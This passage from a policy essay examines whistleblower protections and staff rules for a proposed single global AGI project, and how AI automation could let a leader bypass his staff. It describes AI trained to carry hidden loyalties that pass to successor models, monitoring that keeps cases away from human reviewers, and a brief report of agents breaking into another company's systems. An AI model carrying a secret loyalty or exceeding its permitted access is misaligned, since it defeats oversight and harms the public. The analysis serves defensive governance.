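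The Secretary-General had the power to act in Reilly's case, and several governments had her account. But no independent body published a finding on whether the practice continued, so she never had the kind of evidence the other accusers obtained. Her case is consistent with the explanation but adds little support for it. China, which benefited from the names, could also veto a Secretary-General's second term, though nobody has shown that this affected the outcome.

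The Kompass case is a clearer exception, because Ban Ki-moon received a damning independent report and left the High Commissioner in his post. Bustani's dismissal is the opposite kind of exception, because states removed him without any independent finding.

So evidence alone is not enough to remove a leader, and it is not strictly necessary when powerful states want him gone. Someone must have the power to remove him and prefer using it to leaving him in place. Independent evidence helps because it makes inaction embarrassing and gives hesitant members a respectable reason to vote for removal. It is also the main protection for an honest leader.

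Publicity seems to make it harder to do nothing about an accusation. The court's watchdog had the accusation against Khan for more than five months, but the states sought an investigation only after the press reported it. Journalists also covered the complaints about Kasai and the Santer Commission early on. However, Reilly's superiors and Gurry also attracted hostile coverage, but it did not remove them.

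A better explanation of the three departures would therefore include the fact that the majority in each case had little to lose. The Parliament gained authority by humbling the Commission, and the states that removed Kasai and Khan could replace them without changing what either organisation did. Members would find it much harder to act against a leader whose misconduct benefited them. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, since there are so few cases and it partly relies on knowing how each vote turned out.

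### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and nearly three-quarters are American. They cover 15 industries and include that of Mukesh Kapila, a UN official in Sudan. Beri spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 items of information.

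At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87 per cent) appeared to have moral motives. Many had other motives too. At least a third seemed to bear a grudge, and 27 per cent had some financial incentive. Whistleblowers have an interest in presenting themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts and left a motive blank when they were unsure. This makes the figure more credible, but it still depends largely on what the whistleblowers and journalists chose to disclose.

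Between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. The lower figure in Beri and Baker's range counts only confirmed cases, and the upper figure includes unclear ones. Between 43 and 57 per cent suffered harm to their careers, and between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly. Four people received death threats.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83 per cent had done so by their last report. Van Buitenen, Reilly and the staff who accused Kasai similarly complained internally first and then approached people whom the leader did not control.

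### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

Beri and Baker state that their sample contains only whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, and that it favours famous cases. Readers therefore cannot use it to estimate how often reporting works. Thirty successes would be a success rate of 3 per cent if 1,000 employees had reported their leaders, and 75 per cent if only 40 had, but a researcher who studied only the successes would collect the same data either way.

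The same problem affects conclusions about motives. Even if nearly all successful whistleblowers were principled, that does not show that principled employees usually report, because many of their silent colleagues may have been equally troubled by what they knew. Beri and Baker gathered some information about colleagues who kept quiet, but it was too patchy to publish.

Relying on famous cases probably distorts the retaliation figure as well, because a newspaper is more likely to write about an engineer who loses her job than about one whose manager thanks her and fixes the fault. In the Joint Inspection Unit's survey of UN staff, the figure was only about 13 per cent, but the survey covered many minor matters and excluded people who had already left in disgust. The risk to somebody who accuses an executive head may well lie between the two figures, but neither source measures it.

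The shift towards outside recipients is also partly a result of how the cases were selected. If a manager fixes the problem after an internal report, the whistleblower has no reason to go further and the public never hears of her, so famous cases are mostly those in which internal reporting failed. Beri and Baker note that research without this bias towards famous cases has found the same shift, so it is probably real. The sample still cannot show that employees who go straight to the press will do better than those who report internally first.

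The five cases in the table have similar limits. They improve on the other collection by including leaders who stayed in office, but the press covered all five. Neither collection would include an official who reported her director-general, heard nothing and quietly resigned.

International organisations would have to publish every allegation against an executive head, including those they dropped, and the outcome for both sides before anyone could work out how often such reports succeed. Existing totals do not provide this. Brown quoted a UN expert's finding that the Ethics Office had received 403 inquiries between 2006 and 2014 and established retaliation in four cases. But not all inquiries are claims, and neither figure measures whether the original misconduct stopped. At the criminal court, the watchdog's practice is to record a consultation as a case only if a formal complaint follows,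 although it keeps an internal log. Its published caseload would therefore leave out anyone who asked for help and then decided that complaining was too dangerous.

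## Staff rules for a single global AI developer

The United Nations has been writing staff rules for eighty years, and they still work badly when the accused is the person at the top. A single global AI developer would have to write its own from scratch. Proposals for such a body describe voting shares and security measures in some detail, but contain much less about what staff would promise, whom they could tell about a corrupt director, or who could dismiss them.

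### MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a secure facility that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power everywhere else and make cloud-computing companies block them.

MAGIC would vet job candidates for expertise, conflicts of interest and security risks. Each staff member would see only part of the research, and the facility would monitor their lifestyle. Staff would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar work after they left.

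All these rules protect the facility's secrets from its staff. The proposal includes no oath, no channel for reporting a director and no protection for staff who report one. These omissions are understandable in a short paper mainly concerned with AI that nobody can control. But an employee who told a member state that the director was misusing a model might go to prison for it. The paper also mentions a looser version, with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that each set their own scientific direction. Staff would probably be safer there, since a researcher who fell out with the head of one laboratory might find work at another.

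William MacAskill's plan, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is more recent and much more detailed. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy shares. Members would need the project's approval to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. The project would contract development to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

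The plan ends with a draft treaty in plain English, which covers membership, shares, votes, profits, intellectual property and the location of data centres. The draft has no staff rules and does not create a director, a declaration of office, an investigator, a reporting channel or a tribunal. MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, so he may not have reached the subject yet.

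He relies instead on governments to restrain one another. Under the draft treaty, members are expected to set limits on the AI's behavior, including ones that prevent loyalty to any one country or person. But governments can enforce such a limit only if they learn that someone has broken it, and the engineers who train the model are likely to know first.

### How the work would differ from the UN's

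Most of those engineers would work for a company under ordinary employment contracts, not as international civil servants, and would take no oath to the project. A ban on instructions from governments, like the one in Article 100 of the UN Charter, would not cover them unless the project's contract with the company extended it to them. The company would also have reasons to please the director, who manages its largest contract, and the government of the country where it has its offices.

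Secrecy would be much harder to argue against at this project than at the UN. A leaked UN memo usually causes embarrassment, but a leaked file from this project might contain a model's weights (the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) or instructions for making a pathogen. Leaders would therefore have excellent reasons to classify nearly everything, and a dishonest leader could use the same reasons to hide misconduct.

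Splitting up the work would limit what each person could leak, but also what each could notice. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, all models from 2023 and 2024. So many people would struggle to keep a secret if they all understood the whole project. But if the director gave the improper part of the work to a dozen loyal colleagues, the others might know nothing worth reporting.

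Finally, dismissed staff would struggle to find similar work. An economist fired by the UN can apply to a development bank or a university, but a researcher fired by a global monopoly could not lawfully do the same work for anyone else, even without MAGIC's non-compete clauses. Under the Intelsat plan she could still work on smaller models, and if the project used two companies she might move from one to the other. But both companies would have the same customer, and a warning from the director might stop the second from hiring her.

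### What AI employees can claim today

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report breaches of the law, but some of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates this gap with the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The law offered him little help, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

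California has since filled part of the gap. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protection as a way to learn more than developers choose to publish. The state then passed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger is not illegal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported.

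SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem outside her job may not qualify, and a contractor may not either. The act protects reports to California's Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who supervise the employee or can deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists or foreign governments.

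The European Union's rules are broader. Its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, who may go straight to a public authority without telling their employer first. They may go to the press if the authority fails to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But the directive protects them only if they report a breach of EU law, and it leaves national rules on classified information in place, so a project that classified its work could escape much of it.

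The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending in early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He had tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. The new Congress sits from January 2027, and if the current one does not pass the bill first, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

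Congress could also weaken existing protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a bill in June that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, the bill might suspend SB 53's protections before federal ones replaced them.

None of these laws could be enforced against the project itself if its members gave it the same immunity as the UN. MacAskill's draft treaty has no immunity clause, but states have granted immunity to most comparable organisations. If members left the question to American law, the project would have at most the immunity of a foreign government. The US Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that an international organisation with this level of immunity can still face some lawsuits over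 its commercial activities.

The companies would have no immunity of their own, so their employees would keep any existing rights against them. A company might try to claim the project's immunity by arguing that it had only followed the project's orders. American courts disagree about this argument. In one case, an employee sued a security firm after its client, the Saudi government, refused her an assignment, and an appeals court accepted the firm's argument in 2000. In 2021 another appeals court rejected the spyware company NSO Group's claim to foreign-state immunity.

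SB 53 also would not protect an engineer who reported concerns to the countries that own the project, because the project's governing body would be neither an American authority nor part of the company.

### A report against a US-backed director

Suppose the members appoint a director with American support, and the director secretly orders a company to train a model to favour the US government. An engineer at the company finds the instruction and reports it. The outcome then depends largely on the votes.

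Under the Intelsat plan, votes follow shares. The United States holds 52 per cent, the other eight founders hold 15 per cent between them, and 10 per cent is reserved for countries in good standing. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies' shares carry no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major ones. MacAskill's main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. Major decisions include choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's behaviour and releasing a model, but not appointing or removing a director.

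| Decision | Approval needed | Can the US approve it alone? | Can the US block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing or removing a director | More than half the votes | Yes | Yes |
| Major decision, draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | Usually not | Yes |
| Major decision, main text | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | No | Yes |

The "usually" is necessary because some shares have no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes. The US would then hold 52 of those 77, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, which is enough under the draft treaty to make even major decisions alone. The rule about six founders prevents this, so its omission from the treaty text is important.

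The engineer's manager receives the report first. Only a major decision can replace the company, which gives it some independence from the director, but it also has to deal with the US government. The Frontier Act, a bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That power could help against a reckless company, but here the government holding it would be the one that benefits from the hidden instruction. The manager may well decide that the matter is beyond her authority and do nothing.

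The engineer might then try the project's investigator, if it has one. Since setting up an investigation office is not a major decision, the United States could choose its head, write its mandate and cut its budget without another vote. The treaty would not stop the director from running the office.

The director answers to the board of governors, which has a representative from each country that has made more than 1 per cent of the investment. If the engineer's report reaches the board, the American governor has enough votes to keep it off the agenda, close the case or seal the file, because the other members hold at most 48 per cent between them. The same majority could also dismiss the director in an afternoon, much faster than the states removed Karim Khan from the International Criminal Court. The report would therefore succeed quickly if it shocked Washington, but fail if Washington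 had known all along about what it described.

Adding the director's removal to the list of major decisions would make removal harder. The United States could still block it, and a US government that wanted to dismiss a crooked director would now need other countries to agree. Members should instead make removal easier and treat *appointing* a director as a major decision, so that no country can install one alone.

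The other founders have some means of stopping a director they cannot dismiss. In Forethought's main text, the leaders of all founding members have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder also holds part of the encrypted weights, if technically feasible, and two-thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can decrypt them. The purpose is to guard against an American seizure of the project. A Japanese or Canadian governor who learned of the hidden instruction could therefore act on it without winning a vote. But the draft treaty omits both safeguards, and neither helps a governor who never hears of the report.

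The treaty should require copies of the report to go to all the founders at once, so that the American majority cannot bury it. It could also let any three founders open an investigation, make closing one a major decision, and allow six founders, regardless of their shares, to suspend the director for a month. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan's central idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the US "call[s] the shots day to day". Suspending a director for a month, on evidence, seems a reasonable addition to those decisions, though the United States might object that these powers undermine its control.

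### The oath and the employer

The UN's declaration of office binds staff to the organisation, and the executive head usually decides what the organisation's interests are. The member states of an AI project could instead have staff swear to uphold the project's treaty. An engineer ordered to train a hidden preference into a model could then cite the treaty when objecting.

If staff swore an oath to the treaty, hundreds of people would interpret it for themselves, and some might stop work over a doubtful reading. A spy could deliberately misread it as an excuse to stop work. An oath to serve humanity would be even vaguer, and there would be nobody to rule on what it meant. An oath to the member states would bring back the divided loyalties that the League of Nations tried to end.

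The best compromise is probably an oath to the treaty, with a short list of orders that nobody may give and staff must refuse. The list might include orders to train a model to be secretly loyal to someone, copy weights to an unapproved site, or release a model without the required vote. Staff would follow other doubtful orders and object afterwards, as UN staff do.

Members also have to decide who employs the project's staff. The companies already have experienced teams, and their employees would keep their rights under national law. A company also has some interest in refusing an illegal order from the director, since it could be prosecuted. If the project employed everyone directly, they could all take the oath and have the same protections, but this would be slow to set up, and the director would control everyone's career.

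The members could let companies employ most researchers, while the project itself employs the people who approve releases, test models and guard the weights. These people would have permanent contracts that the director could not end alone. Company staff should also take the oath, and the project's contract with each company should forbid the company from punishing anyone for keeping it.

### Who outside may hear a report

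Members could require staff to report wrongdoing only to the project's own investigators, which would keep secrets safest but leave the director's allies in control. They could instead protect staff who disclose it to anyone, including the press, but that would be reckless if the evidence explained how to build a weapon.

A better rule would name in advance who can receive reports of misconduct. The recipients could include a committee of independent experts and one security-cleared official from each founding member, so that no single government could stop a report. Staff could go to the press only if the recipients failed to act, and they could describe the misconduct but not dangerous technical detail. The deadline for acting should be a week or two, because a crisis might be over before the UN's six months had passed.

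Countries outside the project perhaps have the strongest interest in hearing of its misuse, since the draft treaty commits members not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of non-members in good standing. But few US administrations would sign a treaty that protected engineers who talked privately to China. Non-members could instead nominate some of the independent experts.

### Showing secret evidence safely

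Baker and colleagues designed reporting channels for states that want to check one another's compliance with an AI treaty, and the same methods could be used to check a director. An outside body, the verifier, controls a building near the developer's offices. The developer must regularly send relevant employees there, and every visit lasts the same amount of time, so no one can tell from the visitor log who reported something. Employees speak to the verifier in person because their employer may be monitoring their phones and computers.

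An employee can also check what her leaders have told the verifier. The developer loads its official declarations, such as training code and records of how it used its computers, onto one machine, and she reads those that concern her own work. A representative of each side supervises her, but neither can see the screen, so the verifier learns no secrets and the developer cannot tell which page interested her. The verifier compares cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters a file, to make sure that the developer has given her the same files it declared elsewhere.

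This partly overcomes the problem of divided work. An engineer who sees one small piece of a project may not know that the whole is improper, but she can tell when the official description of her piece is false. The sides agree beforehand on what she may disclose. She may describe a suspected violation and suggest what to investigate, but may not hand over models, data or code.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a serious weakness. If a leader confines misconduct to a small, loyal group, all of its members may be willing to lie. The verifier must also be independent of the director. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries as interviewers, and an AI project could do the same to reassure its smaller members.

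*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another possibility, in which an AI system examines sensitive files and releases only a harmless conclusion. This could protect secrets better than any human inspector. But if one organisation has a monopoly on the best AI, its director's own staff may have built the system that examines the director's files.

### Rewards, anonymity and residence

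According to Baker and colleagues, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines they help to secure, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Such rewards might persuade someone to risk a highly paid career, but they might also encourage false accusations. The proposed remedy is to pay only when independent evidence confirms the claim.

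Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine does not suit misconduct by a director, because there may be no fine. Most of the successful whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to have moral motives, so a prize may matter less to such people than being able to pay the rent. The project could guarantee a whistleblower's income until an independent tribunal decided her case, and for much longer if she won and could not safely return.

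Anonymity costs less but is hard to preserve. If only four people have seen a file, the director can guess who described it. The accused will also find it harder to answer a witness they cannot question. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which concerns a project run by the US government, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests appointing a surrogate to argue an anonymous employee's case. She bases the procedure on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews a technical dissent and the employee can appeal. The panel has to resolve the dispute, whereas managers can acknowledge a report and take no action. She would prefer the project's internal auditors to sit on the panel, but they should not judge a complaint against a director who appoints them.

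An engineer on a work visa who loses her job for whistleblowing could also lose her right to live in the country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes with asylum guarantees as highly feasible within a year. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would halt dangerous AI development instead of giving it to one developer. Their draft also offers whistleblowers asylum and safe conduct, and voids contract terms that would prevent them from speaking out.

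Governments may worry that someone who wants a passport will invent a complaint, or that an engineer with valuable secrets will take them to a rival. Founding members could reduce both risks by offering residence only in their own countries, for a few years at first. The offer should not depend on winning the case, because the staff member needs somewhere to live while the tribunal hears it.

### A tribunal that can give the job back

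If the project had immunity, its employees would need an internal tribunal. The project would also benefit from having one, because a European court might otherwise reject its immunity. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an international organisation's immunity from its workers' claims partly because the workers had another reasonable way to pursue them.

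The UN's tribunals usually let the organisation pay compensation instead of reinstating someone. That is tolerable when a dismissed official can find similar work elsewhere. With only one AI developer, compensation would have to make up for the loss of a whole profession, and a director with a huge budget would willingly pay it to remove a critic. The developer's tribunal should therefore be able to order reinstatement, perhaps in a different team, and to suspend a dismissal within days.

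Judges with this power would sometimes return a difficult employee to a sensitive post, and they would need security clearance to see the evidence. If the United States controlled their clearances, it could control who became a judge by refusing them. Several founders should share the vetting, and appointing a judge should require the same majority as a major decision. The tribunal must also hear complaints from company employees, or the director could avoid the tribunal by having the company punish them.

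### Whether engineers may stop a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse would give even junior technical staff the authority to halt a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. A designated senior colleague would carry out the order. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams, and a credible warning would reach the board within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. She compares this to the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line.

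The main objection is sabotage, since a hostile state's agent or an opponent of the project could repeatedly stop work that costs millions of dollars a day. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause and the compliance team must answer quickly. She thinks letting staff stop work themselves is safer if AI could become dangerous within hours, and that requiring senior approval to extend a pause beyond the first hour limits the damage. That seems right, since an unnecessary hour's delay does little harm compared with the risks she has in mind.

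Her procedure is meant more for a dangerous model than for a dangerous leader. A director who wanted to misuse AI might well use an already trained model, which stopping the next training run would not affect. Staff would also need the power to stop a model from being released, having its instructions changed or getting more access to other systems. Baker and colleagues would let an outside verifier demand, in extreme cases, that a developer turn off its computers during an investigation, though the shutdown would have a high economic cost.

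Any such pause needs a rule about who can end it. If a simple majority of votes is enough, the United States can restart the machines alone before the board has finished reading the engineer's report. The members should require six of the nine founders to agree to a restart, and the director should have no say when the report is about the director.

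## Whether staff can still stop a leader when AI does the work

Engineers with the authority to halt a training run can restrain a director only while he needs engineers. An organisation that builds advanced AI would probably be among the first to replace its own staff with it. The five conditions for a working check all assume human staff, and AI could undermine every one of them. Staff must owe a duty to something other than the leader, see the misconduct, be able to tell someone who can act, be able to withstand reprisal, and do work the leader cannot do without.

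### How AI could free a leader from his staff

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the argument in detail. It is about how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country illegally, but much of its reasoning also applies to the head of an international project. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at the relevant work, and such AI did not exist in 2025.

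Even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or tell someone. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where military rulers handed power back to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. Needing helpers also forces a would-be autocrat to offer a justification that his supporters can believe.

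AI workers could replace the staff who can now stop a leader, and the leader could have them trained to be "loyal", meaning that they put his instructions above everything else. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, since many people will press for AI that obeys the law. But leaders already have authority and would like obedient systems, and it is hard to write rules for when an AI should disobey a legitimate boss. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers want ethical limits on an AI that will replace senior colleagues. Managers object that the limits would reduce productivity, so the AI ends up following any legal order. This could happen without anyone planning anything improper at that stage.

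A leader with such a workforce can do without human staff, and the AI workers owe a duty only to him. The remaining staff also face a greater risk of reprisal, because dismissing them no longer delays his plans. If the director-general of the grain agency had an AI that could process the payment to his brother, the procurement officer's refusal would not stop the payment.

A leader could have an AI trained to favour him while it appears to serve the institution. If that AI then helped to build its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to them, and eventually to systems that governments use. Forethought judged in 2025 that such hidden loyalties were still basic and easy to discover, and that inserting one unnoticed into a prominent model would be very difficult because of the technical work involved. Once AI does that work, there may be no engineer who could notice and report it.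 Detection methods will improve too, but auditors may lack access to the training data or have much weaker AI than the developer.

Finally, a few people could keep the strongest AI for themselves. Rising costs may leave only one or two developers able to build it, and their leaders could restrict access on security grounds while exempting themselves. Staff without access would not know what the best models can do. They might still get a report to a governing body or a government, but the recipient might be unable to verify it or stop a leader with far better AI.

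A single global developer would have this concentration from the start. Forethought warns that nobody outside a lone project would know enough to audit it, and that every government would depend on one supplier. In the interview, Davidson allows that a carefully designed central project could be safer than the present arrangement, in which little constrains the companies, but he thinks several regulated projects would be safer still because they could audit one another's AI.

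The first step describes how rulers have always governed, but the later steps are predictions. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". He gave no estimate for an international project.

The argument about exclusive access became more concrete in spring 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, developed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for public release and limited it to its own staff, some customers and a group of partners, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, who could use it to strengthen their defences. A reassessment of Forethought's argument at the time concluded that a smaller group could now cause serious disruption, and that the nearer danger was a private company deciding alone who could use such a model and who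 could prepare for it. That is a good reason to worry about access, but it is weaker evidence that leaders can do without staff, because Anthropic's employees could use Mythos too.

### How far automation has gone

By late 2026 AI was doing much of the work at leading AI companies, but people still directed it. Anthropic's figures use a scale from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. It "collaborates" if it does large parts of the task under close direction. The other figures below come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from a review of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

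| Measure | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | 26% | August 2026 |
| Share in which Claude either leads or collaborates | More than 90% | August 2026 |
| Share that Claude does with no human involved | None | August 2026 |
| Working time of OpenAI's research agents for each human workday | 3.1 workdays | Mid-August 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours that needed human intervention | More than half | Six months in 2026 |
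| Speed of Anthropic's progress compared with 2024–25 | About double | October 2026 |

The share rose to 26 per cent from less than 1 per cent in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March, which makes the rise slightly faster. The task lengths in OpenAI's figure are estimates of how long a person would need, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded.

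The companies chose and measured these figures themselves. Outsiders have reason to be careful with them, since METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

METR's later review is the best outside evidence. Anthropic let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff between August and October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, though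 METR saw signs that fully autonomous work might soon matter more.

Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said it was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but a dishonest leader would give the same ones. Readers cannot check METR's judgement, so they have to trust it.

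A leader may not need fully autonomous AI to act against his staff's wishes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineering work in which people supply the goal but no longer the method, and notes that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals. A director who wants to misuse AI already has a goal, but he needs enough people to supervise the work. As each person supervises more of it, he can choose them from a smaller and more loyal group.

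He would still have found this difficult in 2026. Most of the longer tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed someone to step in, and that takes people who can recognise when research is going wrong. McCandlish also reported METR's conclusion that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. So the leaders of these companies still needed their technical staff as a group, though probably not any particular engineer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and staff would have much less leverage if it succeeds.

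People were already seeing less of the work. In August, about 30,000 agents were active on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Automated monitors screened every action, and a second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review. Only about 50 cases a week, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reached human reviewers. This may be a sensible way to find malfunctioning agents, but whoever sets the review priorities also decides which cases people see. A director with that power could keep his own instructions from reaching human reviewers.

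OpenAI reports a smaller sign of the same change. Its researchers had begun to ask agents instead of colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. This saves time, but fewer people hear about one another's projects. Whistleblowers often learn of misconduct by accident, like the procurement officer who recognised a surname, and such discoveries become rarer when colleagues have less reason to talk.

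### How AI company staff have used their leverage

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed that an AI company needs its staff, though they used their power to save a leader rather than stop one. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the employees' letter.

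OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not use that power effectively because the company would have been worth little without its employees, and they refused to work for a board that had dismissed him. The staff sided with their leader against the governing body, whereas the usual hope is that staff will refuse to help a leader who defies it. Indispensable staff can check whichever side they oppose, even when that side is in the right.

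The employees may have had reasons besides loyalty to back Altman. The board gave them almost no explanation, and many stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that his dismissal put in doubt. A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and concluded that his conduct had not required it. If the directors had published specific evidence, as the independent experts did before the Santer Commission resigned, more employees might have sided with them.

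Collective action was easy in this episode because each signature made the next one safer and Microsoft's offer meant that nobody risked unemployment. Employees of a single global developer would have no rival to join. They would also find it riskier to sign a letter against their chief, since he could still dismiss the first few signatories.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that staff will act together on principle as well as to keep a popular boss. But the letter was about the pace of AI development, and employees could sign it without accusing their own company's head of anything. Signing also withdraws no labour, so it puts less pressure on a leader than the OpenAI employees' threat to leave.

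Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted wide attention. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Within days the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development. The letter and the resignation may both have contributed, but so may OpenAI's discovery in July that its agents had broken into another company's systems. In October METR still found Anthropic improving its models at about double the earlier rate. That was only weeks after the chief executive's appeal, so it is too early to tell whether the companies have changed anything besides their public statements.

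### Using the time before automation is complete

The best reply to Forethought's argument is that staff do not lose their leverage all at once. While leaders still need them, staff can insist on safeguards that will last after that need ends. In the AXRP interview, Davidson urges employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle. He also wants them to seek confirmation that nobody is training the AI to serve the company's leaders, rather than wait for a reason to suspect it. This is good advice, because a leader who hides his intentions well will give them no such reason, but he may find it harder to explain refusing an inspection.

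Davidson opposes employees secretly altering a model so that it could never help a leader seize power. He thinks everyone should treat this as taboo because it is so similar to inserting a secret loyalty, and that a company's procedures should prevent both.

Forethought recommends that developers publish rules for how their AI behaves and train it to follow them, and that several independent groups test whether it does. Developers would also record how their own staff use the AI, and someone would review the records. Different human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work. Employees from several teams would keep both access to the most capable research AI and a say in how the company develops and uses it. The security measures would have to work against senior executives as well as outsiders.

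For a single global developer, the most useful of these is probably dividing control among human teams. This would keep some people in a position to refuse orders after the project no longer needed their technical skills. The member states would have to pay them to do work that AI could do faster, and a director could present that as waste. The states should accept the cost so that no one person can control the project alone.

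Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives four reasons to adopt them anyway. Some, such as the terms of a contract with a government, cannot be changed without another party's agreement. Others will be harder to attack if they impose little burden and people understand their purpose. Some leaders might take power only if an easy opportunity arose, and safeguards could prevent that. Finally, as long as nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have an interest in ensuring that nobody can.

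The first of these reasons is the strongest because it does not depend on the leader's restraint. The last is the weakest for a body with one director, who would know that he was best placed to misuse the AI. Member states would be wise to set the safeguards before appointing anyone, and to prevent any director or single country from changing them.

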